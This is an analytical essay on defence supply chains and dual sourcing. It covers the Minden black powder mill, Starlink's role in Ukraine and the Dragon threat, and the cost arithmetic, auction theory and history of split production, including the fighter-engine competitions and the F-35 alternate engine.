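In June 2021 an explosion stopped production at the only black powder mill in the United States, in Minden, Louisiana. Small amounts of black powder, the original form of gunpowder, ignite stronger explosives in more than 300 types of munition, from rifle bullets to Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to The Week's *U.S. production of bullets, shells, and missiles sidelined by explosion*.

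Later that year the mill's owner, Hodgdon Powder Company, decided to end production there and consider selling the business, according to a statement quoted by The Truth About Guns. The government therefore needed a new owner as well as a repaired factory. Estes Energetics bought the business, and in August 2022 the Pentagon put $3.5 million into a $5.3 million project to reopen the mill, according to DSIAC's *Defense Department Invests to Re-establish Domestic Production of Critical Propellant*.

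Estes restarted the mill and won a Pentagon supply contract in September 2023, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Estes Energetics Establishes New Manufacturing Facility at Camp Minden*. A smaller explosion in October 2024 forced another evacuation but hurt nobody, the Associated Press reported in *Explosion confirmed at Camp Minden’s Goex facility, employees evacuated* (2024). There had been several other explosions at the site since the business moved there in 1997, according to the Webster Parish Journal's *Investigation continues at Camp Minden, Goex; many others exist from the past* (2024).

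In September 2026 another owner, Voyager Technologies, announced in *America's Only Black Powder Plant Is Back in Production* (2026) that the mill was producing again after modernisation. Voyager says that no other material can replace black powder, and that approving a munition with a substitute could take years and might fail. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but few buyers would want to redesign 300 munitions to avoid one ingredient.

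A second mill on a different site would have protected the Pentagon against both the explosions and Hodgdon's decision to leave. The reopening cost very little compared with the weapons that depend on the powder. But a new mill would cost more, and military orders might be too small to keep two in business. A large stock of powder might have been cheaper protection.

The Pentagon already uses stocks in this way for night-vision equipment. It relies on one foreign manufacturer for a special glass, which the company makes in batches every few years to refill an American reserve, according to the Department of Defense's *Assessing and Strengthening the Manufacturing and Defense Industrial Base and Supply Chain* (2018). Supplies of the equipment kept up with the extra demand from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

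The same review describes two cases in which a second supplier was not enough. The United States had two manufacturers of flares, which aircraft release to distract heat-seeking missiles. Both suffered explosions and shut down for a time, and both then had trouble with quality and deliveries. The accidents were separate, but orders had been falling and neither company had much reason to invest in its factory, so depending on the same customer may have made both less safe. The military also once had two manufacturers of its main non-rechargeable battery, but together they still struggled to meet wartime demand because they had too little spare capacity.

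### Hidden dependence among smaller suppliers

Sole suppliers are often several steps down the supply chain from the company that sells the finished weapon. The 2018 review found only one qualified source of chaff, the metal-coated fibres that confuse radar, and only one forge that made and repaired propeller shafts for the Navy. The only qualified American maker of a strong polyester fibre for military tents had already closed. In May 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) still counted only two main suppliers of solid rocket motors, which power many missiles.

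The Pentagon usually lets its main contractors choose their own suppliers. Christine Michienzi, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that many of these suppliers are single or sole sources, which contractors choose because they are cheaper.

It's hard to say what share of munitions suppliers are in this position. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2018) reports that one air-to-ground missile programme depended on more than 100 suppliers and more than 1,000 different parts. Individual programmes knew a good deal about their own suppliers, but the Pentagon did not collect this information in a standard form or make full use of it centrally. It could therefore buy missiles from two companies without realising that both relied on the same small factory.

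### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began working in Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A cyberattack had just disconnected many users of a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, run by the American company Viasat. Starlink replaced that network and soon became the army's main way of connecting frontline units and drone operators.

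The best-known dispute about Starlink's coverage concerns Crimea. In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on, because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. SpaceX had declined to extend its service for an attack, rather than cutting off a service that troops were already using.

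In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had also ordered an actual shutdown in late September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. A Ukrainian military official said troops lost their connection and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If true, this is the clearest known example of a private supplier changing the course of a battle, but the account rests largely on unnamed sources.

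In September 2022 SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of the service in Ukraine, which it put at nearly $400 million for the next year, according to CNN. Musk dropped the request in October, after it became public, and the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract. The New York Times reported that the contract gave the Pentagon control over where several hundred new terminals would work. A contract can therefore limit a supplier's leverage even when there is no second supplier.

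On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. SpaceX blamed a failure of internal software that ran its core network. A deliberate shutdown would have the same effect on soldiers. Any independent network would help in an outage, but it would protect Ukraine against a political decision to cut service only if its owner and home government were willing to keep it running.

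The supplier's home government may have leverage too. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to accept a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but also that he would never do so.

Control over the network has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government allowed only registered terminals to connect in Ukraine, which blocked terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission.

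Ukraine has had a small alternative to Starlink, a German-funded satellite service from the French company Eutelsat. In April 2025 it had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. It could have kept some headquarters connected during the July outage, but not the whole front. Europe's planned IRIS² satellite network is not due to be complete until about 2030. Even an alternative as large as Starlink might not have provided service for the attack near Crimea, because another company could also have feared escalation.

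### The threat to withdraw Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts would save billions of dollars. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

Ben-Itzhak points out that missions continued and no astronauts were stranded. But NASA had no American alternative to Dragon ready, because Boeing's Starliner still had technical problems. Without Dragon, NASA would probably have had to rely on Russia's Soyuz, as it had for nearly a decade after the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, paying up to $80 million a seat and about $4 billion in total.

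The government's threat was just as hard to carry out. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts for possible cuts and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. SpaceX would have faced lawsuits if it had broken its contracts, but winning them would not have given NASA another spacecraft.

A working second spacecraft would have made Musk's threat much less serious, but it would also have made it easier for a president to punish a company for its owner's political views. A second supplier gives the government more power, and the public benefits only if officials use that power well. The same issue arises in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models.

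### Why a supplier might hold back

A company that depends on government contracts has strong reasons not to use its leverage. Carril and Duggan make this argument about prices, and it applies even more to an open threat, because a threat is harder to hide than a high price. SpaceX also needs government licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. The Dragon episode fits this argument, since Musk backed down the same day.

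But the government must be able to buy elsewhere, or at least do without the product for a time. The contract review suggests that it could do neither for much of what SpaceX provides. This is a reason to want a second supplier even if the government rarely buys from it, because the first would then risk losing business.

The restraint also weakens as a company finds other customers. Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of SpaceX's roughly $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Masoud. Some of Starlink's customers are governments, but many are households and businesses. Insiders' shares in SpaceX also carry ten votes each, more than ordinary investors' shares, so other shareholders would find it hard to stop Musk from acting against the company's financial interests.

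Ukraine had even less financial influence over SpaceX. Poland, which paid for many of Ukraine's terminals, said its bill was about $50 million a year, less than 0.5 per cent of Starlink's revenue in 2025.

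## What a second supplier costs and what it is worth

The third premise, that a second supplier is worth more than it costs, is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### The cost of dividing production

On a learning curve, the nth unit costs A·n^b, where A is the cost of the first unit and b is the base-2 logarithm of the curve's slope. The exponent b is about −0.152 on a 90% curve and about −0.322 on an 80% curve.

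Suppose a government wants 1,000 missiles and any firm's first missile costs $1 million. On an 80% learning curve, where unit cost falls by 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, one firm would spend $159 million making all of them. If one firm makes 600 and another makes 400, and neither learns from the other, they spend $112 million and $85 million. The total of $197 million is 24% higher, so prices would have to fall by about a fifth for the government to break even. The percentage increase is smaller on flatter curves. These figures leave out the cost of setting up the second firm.

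| Learning curve | One producer | Two producers, 60/40 | Extra cost | Price cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $159 million | $197 million | 24% | 19% |
| 85% | $258 million | $302 million | 17% | 15% |
| 90% | $412 million | $456 million | 11% | 10% |

In *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, Harrison (2012) treats 80–90% as a reasonable range for the slope of a learning curve. Curves are flatter where machines do most of the work, because the savings come from workers improving with practice.

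Adding the second firm late costs more. If the first firm has already built 1,000 missiles and the government splits the next 1,000, the newcomer starts with its most expensive units. The extra cost is about 19% on a 90% learning curve and 51% on an 80% curve.

All these figures are for a newcomer that learns nothing from the established firm. If drawings and training let it start as though it had already built 100 missiles, the 24% loss in the original example falls to about 12%. Johnstone (2024) studied how much knowledge passes between factories, using the cost records of American Second World War bombers that several companies built at once. But the established firm may not want to help. When the US Navy had Pratt & Whitney build a General Electric engine in the 1980s, General Electric had little incentive to give its rival detailed instructions, according to *The Mechanisms and Value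 of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011).

Overheads can raise the cost further, because two half-used factories cost more to run than one full one. Acquisition Talk's *Providing two or more sources of production doesn’t always lead to higher* (2019) argues that costs rise if the first firm built its factory for the whole order, but need not rise if both firms plan for a split from the start.

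Competition may also make firms learn faster. Washington (1997), in *A Review of the Literature*, describes Kratz and Cox's suggestion that competition brings an immediate drop in cost and then a steeper learning curve. If competition steepened the curve from 90% to just under 89%, two firms could make the 1,000 missiles for no more than one firm would spend. It is hard to know whether this happens because, as Harrison points out, a proper test would mean running the same programme with and without competition.

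### RAND's break-even test

A buyer can make a sensible decision without predicting how far prices will fall. The American research organisation RAND uses a method called "required cost reduction", which works backwards from the break-even point. RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009) applies it to weapons.

An analyst first estimates what the order would cost from one supplier, then what it would cost from two if competition had no effect on prices. The second estimate includes the second firm's tools and tests, as well as the higher unit costs that result when each firm builds fewer units and learns less from experience. The difference between the estimates is what competition would have to save. The analyst expresses it as a percentage of the spending open to competition and compares it with the savings in similar past programmes.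 If competition needs to save 8% and has usually saved 15%, a second supplier is a reasonable choice on price alone. If it needs to save 40%, the government must have another reason for wanting one.

In the missile example, spending $20 million to set up the second firm would raise the required saving from 10% to 14% on the 90% learning curve, and from 19% to 30% on the 80% curve. Dominy and colleagues report that RAND found dual sourcing most likely to pay for itself when the learning curve is fairly flat, the set-up cost is low compared with the first unit's cost, and the order is large.

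In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (2012), Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues made a break-even calculation of this kind for the F-35 fighter. Pratt & Whitney was developing one engine for it, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing another until their programme was cancelled in 2011. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that having both engines would add $8.8 billion to costs in 2006 prices, before any savings from competition. About half of that would go to operating and supporting the engines, since the military would have to pay for two sets of software and engineering support over several decades.

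Because much of this spending lay far in the future, they discounted it at 3% a year, to $5.1 billion. To recover that sum, competition would have had to cut the cost of buying the engines by 40%. Two earlier engine competitions had saved 11–18%. If the companies had also competed for the support work, the required saving would have fallen to 18% of the combined cost, but the Pentagon had not usually bought engines that way, and there was no record of what it might save. Ordering 50% more engines would have lowered the required saving only to 16%.

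The test is reliable only if the analyst's estimate of savings is accurate, and a low bid does not always save money. Levenson (2014), in *DoD Acquisition—To Compete or Not Compete*, simulated competitions between two firms that could not accurately predict their own costs. The winner tended to be the firm that had underestimated its costs the most. Under a fixed-price contract, the government paid less on average, but competition made it pay more in about a third of the simulations, and a firm that loses too much may be unable to finish the work. Under a cost-plus contract, the government paid the true cost anyway, so the low bid mainly produced an overrun. Levenson's competitions had a single winner, but underestimated costs could also make a split order look cheaper than it is.

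### How a split changes the bidding

A firm that is certain to receive part of an order has less reason to offer a low price. Harrison modelled the purchase of 100 units of an imaginary weapon on an 85% learning curve, with development costs of $2,000 and a first unit cost of $1,000. Buying from a sole supplier would cost the government between $46,372 and $50,809, depending on the supplier's profit. Splitting the order 60/40 between two firms would cost at least $59,005.

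The gap between the two lowest figures is about $12,600. The second development programme accounts for $2,000 of it and lost learning for about $7,600. The remaining $3,000 or so comes from the bidding. A firm that makes 40 units has an average cost of $550 per unit, against $500 for a firm that makes 60. Neither firm has a reason to bid much below $550, since it will get an order for 40 units even if it loses. The firm with the larger share therefore makes a profit of about 10% even when both bids are as low as they are likely to go.

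With an even split, both firms receive half the order whatever they bid, so each asks for the highest price allowed. An 80/20 split gives them more to compete for, but the government may pay a very high price for the loser's small batch. Harrison's range for that case runs from $55,430 to $75,183. Holding several rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the winner of the first gains so much experience that the loser cannot catch up, and both then charge as much as they can for their expected shares.

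Harrison could bring the cost down to roughly the sole-source level by starting with small orders and giving all the remaining orders to the winner of the last round. But the government would then have only one supplier again. Buyers can instead rotate their orders so that neither firm gets too far ahead, according to an experiment by Lewis and Yildirim that Dominy and colleagues describe. This costs more at first but can save money over time by preventing a monopoly.

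Harrison's model understates the case for a second supplier because it caps a sole supplier's profit at 10%, which excludes the possibility that the supplier exploits the buyer's dependence to charge more. TransDigm's profits on aircraft parts were often many times higher. Where a buyer cannot see or control its supplier's costs, even a badly designed split between two suppliers might be cheaper than relying on one.

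### Coordination without an agreement

Two firms may also keep prices high without speaking to each other. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) studies auctions in which each firm offers one price for the whole order and another for part of it, and the buyer chooses the cheapest combination.

Suppose either firm can make a whole order for $100 million or half of it for $45 million, perhaps because the whole order would require overtime. If only one firm can win, competition should push the price down to about $100 million. Now suppose the buyer allows a split, and each firm asks $55 million for half and $110 million for everything. The buyer pays $110 million either way and divides the order, and each firm earns $10 million. A firm that undercut its rival to win the whole order would earn slightly less than that, so neither has a reason to try. Splitting the order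 cuts the production cost to $90 million, but the firms keep the saving and the buyer pays about $10 million more than if only one firm could win.

Anton and Yao (1992) explain in *Coordination in split award auctions* that when a buyer can split a contract between two firms, either firm can block the split by asking a very high price for its half. For a split to happen, both must therefore offer a half at a price that makes the split attractive to the buyer, and this need to cooperate weakens competition between them.

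The example changes if learning makes small orders expensive. If half the order costs each firm $60 million, splitting the order costs $120 million, and a buyer looking only at price will never split it. The buyer would have to guarantee the second firm a share, which brings back the problem in Harrison's model.

Splitting an order can still benefit the buyer when nobody knows in advance whether one producer or two will be cheaper. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009), in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, found that in this case firms bid higher for the whole order than in a winner-take-all auction, but the buyer pays less when it chooses a split, so it gains overall if splits are likely enough. They also examined bids from one American defence programme, which fitted the idea that firms sometimes bid high for the whole order in the hope of getting a share, though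 a single programme is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Explicit collusion is a separate danger. Burnett and Kovacic, in *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy*, mention early accounts from a late-1980s Pentagon corruption investigation suggesting that contractors had responded to new competition rules by rigging bids. Such an agreement is relatively easy to make and enforce when only two firms bid against each other year after year.

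### Investment and new entrants

A second supplier can keep a developer's prices down, but it also reduces the developer's reward for a good design. Suppose a company could spend $80 million of its own money on a better design and earn $100 million from producing it. If the government plans to give 40% of production to another firm, the company expects to earn only $60 million, less than the design would cost, so it will not invest. The government may then pay slightly less per unit but get a worse product.

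In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) modelled defence buying and concluded that a second source is often of limited value, and that in many cases the government does better with a single supplier. Dominy and colleagues recommend dual sourcing only where the technology is mature and price is the main concern. By that standard, dual sourcing would suit an established missile much better than a new kind of satellite.

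A government can discipline a developer by threatening to buy elsewhere, without paying for a second production line. In the early 1990s McDonnell Douglas's C-17 military transport aircraft was late and over budget. The Pentagon put the programme on probation for two years from the end of 1993 and invited offers of existing aircraft. Boeing proposed a version of its 747, and because that aircraft already existed, the threat cost little. The C-17 improved, and the Pentagon bought the remaining 80 of the 120 planned. According to Dominy and colleagues, the last 100 of the 120 cost $21.8 billion in 1993 prices. That was 17% less than an independent estimate made in 1993 but only 5% less than the Air Force's own, so the size of the saving depends on which forecast was right.

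Guaranteeing the loser a share costs the buyer money, but it can also create competition by attracting companies that would otherwise not bid. A newcomer might have to spend $30 million to enter a competition, with a one-in-five chance of winning a contract worth $100 million in profit. Its expected profit of $20 million would not cover the cost of entry, so it would stay away. If the winner instead earned $80 million and the loser $20 million, the newcomer could expect $32 million and would have a reason to enter.

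Klotz and Chatterjee (1995), in *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, analysed two rounds of buying in which firms learn from production and must pay to enter. They found that dual sourcing reduced the buyer's expected cost in some cases, and that the argument for it was often stronger if the buyer could not commit to a long contract. Governments often cannot make that commitment. GeoEye's ten-year satellite imagery contract, for example, turned out to be a series of one-year decisions.

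### The value of a backup

A second supplier may provide a backup as well as lower prices. Its expected yearly value as a backup is p × L × s × r, where p is the chance that the main supplier stops in a given year, L is the loss if there is no substitute, s is the share of the lost supply that the backup can replace, and r is the chance that the backup works when the government needs it.

Suppose the main supplier has a 5% chance of stopping in any year, and a stoppage would cost the country $20 billion. A backup could replace half the supply and has an 80% chance of working. Its expected value is 0.05 × $20 billion × 0.5 × 0.8, or $400 million a year. A government might reasonably pay more than this to avoid a catastrophe, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

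The value falls quickly if the backup is small or likely to fail at the same time as the main supplier:

| Backup | s | r | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, replaces half the supply | 0.5 | 0.8 | $400 million |
| Half of the main supplier's failures also stop it | 0.5 | 0.4 | $200 million |
| Independent, replaces a tenth of the supply | 0.1 | 0.8 | $80 million |
| Small, and shares half of the failures | 0.1 | 0.4 | $40 million |

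Only spare capacity should count towards s. A firm that already makes 40% of a product and has no room to expand cannot replace any of the other 60%. Dividing the work between two such firms reduces the supply lost when one fails, but it also adds a second firm that can fail.

If competition for F-35 engine purchases had saved 11–18%, as in earlier competitions, those savings alone would have recovered $1.4–2.3 billion of the second engine's $5.1 billion cost. To justify the second engine, its other benefits would have had to be worth the remaining $2.8–3.7 billion, or roughly $100–135 million a year over the life of the programme.

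Woolsey and colleagues said that with a second engine, a fault in one would no longer ground most of the country's fighters, but they did not put a price on this benefit. If the two engines were equally reliable, the average number of grounded aircraft would be about the same as with one, but the whole fleet would rarely be grounded at once. That could well be worth $135 million a year if losing every fighter for a month is much worse than losing half of them for two months.

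### Common-cause failure

Two suppliers provide much less protection if the same event can stop both. If each has a 5% chance of stopping in a year and their failures are independent, both will stop in the same year about once in 400 years. If one in ten of each supplier's failures comes from an event that stops both, both will stop in the same year about once in 140 years.

A shared cause of failure can be a component, a place or a customer. All three versions of the F-35 use the same software as well as the same engine, and Harrison warned that a cyberattack or a programming error could therefore affect much of America's air power. A second engine would not have reduced that risk. The two American flare manufacturers shared a customer whose orders were falling.

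The cheapest kind of second supplier often protects against the fewest kinds of shared failure. If two firms build the same design, the government pays for development once and is protected against a fire or strike at one factory, but a design fault affects both firms' products. Using two different designs protects against that too, but it means paying to develop, test and maintain two products. Even then, both products may depend on a part from the same small factory.

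### What a government can estimate

Of the four quantities in the formula, s is usually the easiest to estimate. Officials can inspect the backup supplier's factory, count its staff and check whether its product fits their equipment. They also need to ask how soon the supplier could expand production, because capacity that arrives after two years is of little use in a six-month emergency.

A government can estimate r if it buys from the backup regularly. For a company that has never delivered anything, the estimate is mostly a guess. Engineers can look for shared components, but they may miss some, so r will probably be lower than they estimate.

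Past records help estimate p for accidents and technical faults, but serious stoppages are rare and the records are short. Twenty years without a stoppage are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 14%. In the $400 million example, a 14% chance would raise the backup's value to about $1.1 billion, while a 1% chance would lower it to $80 million.

Records are little help in estimating how likely an owner is to withdraw a product or threaten to. A second supplier may also lower that likelihood, because a threat to stop is less useful when the customer can go elsewhere. The formula omits this effect, so it undervalues protection against leverage. But a main supplier with fewer orders may spend less on maintenance and become more likely to fail.

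The loss, L, is often the hardest to estimate. Analysts can work out the cost of delayed satellites or idle factories, but not the cost of losing a battle. They can at least compare a second supplier with other ways to reduce the loss. If a stockpile halves L in the original example, the second supplier's value falls from $400 million to $200 million a year, and the government may not need both.

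Even a rough estimate of what resilience is worth can improve the decision, because it lowers the saving that competition has to produce. Suppose a government spends $1.5 billion a year with one supplier. Splitting the order on a 90% curve adds about $165 million a year, and supporting the second firm adds another $100 million. Competition would have to save 16% to cover these costs. If the protection from having a backup is worth $200 million a year, the required saving falls to 4%. If it is worth $400 million, the second supplier is worth its cost even if prices do not fall.

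## Dual sourcing: splitting orders between two producers

Governments have tried dual sourcing mostly for weapons. An American competition between fighter engines became the standard example of its benefits, but a study of four missile programmes concluded that dual sourcing lost money in all four.

### Same design or different designs

A buyer must first decide whether its two suppliers will make the same product or different designs. Two designs give more protection but cost more to develop. The US Air Force bought fighter engines of two different designs in the 1980s.

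The alternative is to have two firms build one design. In a leader-follower programme, the firm that developed the product (the leader) teaches a rival (the follower) to make it, handing over drawings and sending engineers to the rival's factory. The follower typically starts by assembling kits of the leader's parts, then makes the parts itself, and can bid against the leader once its product passes the buyer's tests. The leader has little reason to help, but the Navy reduced that problem with its Tomahawk cruise missile by choosing two companies that each had something to teach the other. General Dynamics knew how to build the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system, and they exchanged this knowledge until both could make the complete missile.

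Under either arrangement, the buyer can hold a yearly contest for the larger share. Each firm quotes prices for several quantities, and a firm that loses one year can win back its share the next. The prize can instead be a higher rate of profit, which the Navy paid the cheaper supplier for seven components of the Trident missile, according to GAO's *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984).

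GAO examined 55 expensive items that the Army, Navy and Air Force bought in the 1981 financial year, and confirmed that 27 had at least two producers at once. Dual-source contracts made up only 4–5% of the services' spending on aircraft, missiles, vehicles, weapons, ammunition and electronics. The buying offices mostly wanted factories that could expand production in a war, and they judged the results by that standard. Price was not the main reason for any of the contracts.

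### The Great Engine War

In 1970 Pratt & Whitney beat General Electric for the contract to develop the F100 engine for the twin-engined F-15 fighter. The Air Force later put the same engine in the single-engined F-16. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* describes how the F100 began to suffer from "stall stagnation" soon after it entered service in 1974. The pilot had to shut the stalled engine down and restart it in flight, and an F-16 pilot had no other engine to rely on in the meantime. The F100 also wore out quickly, which made it expensive to operate.

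Bolkcom (2009), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, attributes much of the engine trouble to rushed development. F-15 pilots also flew the aircraft harder than the engineers had expected. Pratt & Whitney was reluctant to fix all the faults without more money, and the Air Force had no other supplier to turn to. Drewes (1987) explains in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* that the winner of a design contest could normally count on every later order.

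General Electric was able to compete because the government paid to develop its engine, which the company adapted from one it had designed for the B-1 bomber. Congress provided $82.5 million, and the Pentagon added $33 million from a fund for re-engining the Navy's F-14. GAO's *Is the Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* (1980) found no assurance that the result would be more reliable or durable. According to Bolkcom, the Pentagon eventually spent more than $376 million on the new engine, the F110, and a larger sum, $600 million, on improving the existing supplier's F100.

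In 1983 the Air Force asked General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to quote for an estimated 2,000 engines and to price several ways of splitting the order. Pratt & Whitney's prices rose steeply for anything less than the full order, and it nearly received nothing in the first year, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025). In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. It accepted Pratt & Whitney's higher price to keep the competition going, and committed to only one year so that both firms' performance could influence later orders.

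GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The two offers were comparable for a full order, but General Electric's was better for a split, mainly because of its warranty terms. In return for the extra cost, the Air Force expected savings in later competitions, more responsive suppliers, more factory capacity in case of war and protection against interruptions. GAO considered the decision reasonable.

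Pratt & Whitney then cut its prices and treated its customer better. By 1990 it had won back most of the orders, as figures in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* show:

| Financial year | General Electric engines | Pratt & Whitney engines | Pratt & Whitney's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 46% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 44% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 55% |
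| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 61% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 64% |

The Air Force's savings are harder to measure, because nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival. The Air Force had predicted savings of $3 billion over 20 years. Woolsey and colleagues estimated savings of 11–18% for this contest and a Navy one. Pratt & Whitney, which was then trying to prevent a similar contest for the F-35, said in 2006 that there was no evidence of savings.

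The evidence on reliability is better. Reliability per thousand flying hours doubled, according to Breaking Defense's *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* (2026). Competition was probably not the only cause. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) also credits experienced managers, well-designed contracts and the low technical risk of modifying engines that already worked. But Pratt & Whitney had been slow to fix the F100 when it was the only supplier, and according to most studies Bolkcom reviewed, the Air Force wanted a more responsive contractor more than lower prices.

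The Navy's contest for its F/A-18 fighter engine worked less well. Both companies built the same General Electric design, so they could compete on cost but could not offer a better engine. Bolkcom reports that analysts did not see the same benefits.

General Electric and Pratt & Whitney kept competing for sales to foreign air forces after the U.S. Air Force's yearly contests ended in 1994. General Electric has now made about 3,400 F110s, and Pratt & Whitney more than 3,800 F100s. The Air Force's newest version of the F-15 uses the F110, so the second supplier the service paid for around 1980 is still useful.

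### Did dual sourcing save money on missiles?

Estimates of the savings from dual sourcing vary widely, even for missiles, which look like good candidates because the services buy thousands of the same design over many years. *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, 2011) examined missiles, engines and ships and reported average net savings of more than 30%. According to Bolkcom, a review of older studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found average savings of 14.6%. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), from Virginia Tech, examined prices in four missile programmes and found losses in all of them.

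In 1984 GAO could not tell whether dual sourcing saved money, because the Pentagon had compared costs and benefits for only one of the 27 items. Two earlier GAO reports, on the Maverick and HARM missiles, had reached a similar conclusion. The auditors did find that newer producers offered the lower price on half of the items, even though they had been making them for an average of two years less than the established firms. This does not show a net saving, since the government may have spent more on setting up the newer producers than it saved through lower prices.

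Much of the disagreement is about what one supplier would have charged. The 1990 study found that the rate of production explained a good deal of the difference between the contractors' prices, and a change in that rate can easily hide a loss from splitting the order. Suppose one factory makes 500 missiles a year for $1 million each and could make 1,000 for $900,000 each, because it would spread the cost of rent and equipment over more missiles. The government doubles its order to 1,000 and divides it between two factories, which both charge $950,000 per missile. It pays $50 million less than it would have at the old price, but $50 million more than the first factory would have charged for the whole order.

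Gansler and colleagues would object to the assumption that a sole supplier passes on its lower costs. They argue that without competitors, a firm's costs often stay flat or rise, because weapons programmes change frequently and each change lets the firm ask for more money. If the first factory had kept its price at $1 million, the $50 million saving would be real.

Comparing missiles that have one producer with missiles that have two can understate the savings from dual sourcing. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, followed a group of tactical missiles over time and found that the Pentagon was more likely to add a second producer after the first had shown problems with quality control. Such a missile may be expensive to make whoever builds it. If it costs $1.1 million with two producers and would have cost $1.2 million with one, dual sourcing has saved $100,000,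 but the missile still costs more than a trouble-free one from a single producer at $1 million.

Lyon corrected for how the Pentagon chose which programmes to dual-source and found that dual sourcing reduced procurement costs significantly. This is stronger evidence than price comparisons for four programmes, because it addresses the differences between dual-sourced missiles and the rest. But Lyon also found that the Pentagon used dual sourcing more where the two firms would struggle to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Similar savings might not appear in a market where the same two firms compete year after year and can easily predict each other's bids.

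### The F-35's second engine

Congress tried to repeat the engine war with the F-35. Both companies competing to build the aircraft had chosen a Pratt & Whitney engine, the F135, which was based on the F-22's engine. Congress feared a monopoly in fighter engines, so in 1996 it ordered the Pentagon to provide for competition. General Electric, with Rolls-Royce, developed an interchangeable alternative called the F136.

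The Pentagon gave General Electric a $2.4 billion contract in mid-2005 to develop an alternate engine for the F-35, then withdrew its support four months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009). The Pentagon asked Congress to end the programme in each of its next four budgets, but Congress kept funding it and had provided about $2.5 billion by the end of the 2009 financial year. The estimated cost of finishing the engine rose from $900 million, Bolkcom's figure in February 2009, to $1.9–2.9 billion in the Congressional Research Service's later *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. Congress stopped the funding in 2011, and the Pentagon cancelled the engine that April.

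Three official studies in 2007 used the same data but reached very different estimates of how much competition would have to save to cover its extra cost. GAO's figure was about 12%, the Pentagon's own cost analysts calculated 25.6%, and Woolsey and colleagues reported 40% for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Part of the difference came from what each study counted as an extra cost. GAO estimated that continuing with two engines would require a further $3.6–4.5 billion, whereas the institute counted $8.8 billion.

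The Pentagon's analysts assumed that General Electric would match Pratt & Whitney's price in the first year of competition, that prices would immediately fall by 5%, and that costs would then decline faster than before. Even with these assumptions, which favoured a second engine, they doubted that the programme would recover its cost. They thought it could do so only by 2040, if the companies also competed for maintenance work.

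Supporters therefore relied heavily on the value of a backup engine, since F-35s might make up 95% of America's manned fighters by 2035, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2009. Opponents replied that faults serious enough to ground a whole fleet were extremely rare and that two designs would mean twice as many faults to fix. When Pentagon officials first tried to cancel the F136, they judged the risk acceptable because the F135 and the F-22's engine were doing well. GAO found that they had not done an up-to-date analysis of the engines' lifetime costs, savings and benefits.

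A second engine might also have made it easier for the F-35 to carry added weight. Fighters gain an average of 7.2% in weight between the final design review and entry into service as engineers add equipment, according to the Pentagon's analysts. They warned in 2007 that the F135 was already close to its temperature limits and would need more modification than the F136 to produce extra thrust.

The warning about heat was justified. The F-35's electronics needed much more cooling than its designers had planned for. The engine has to supply the air for that cooling, which makes the engine run hotter and wear out sooner. In 2023 congressional auditors estimated that the extra maintenance would cost $38 billion over the life of the fleet. The F136 might have coped better, but it never entered service, so we don't know what other faults it would have had.

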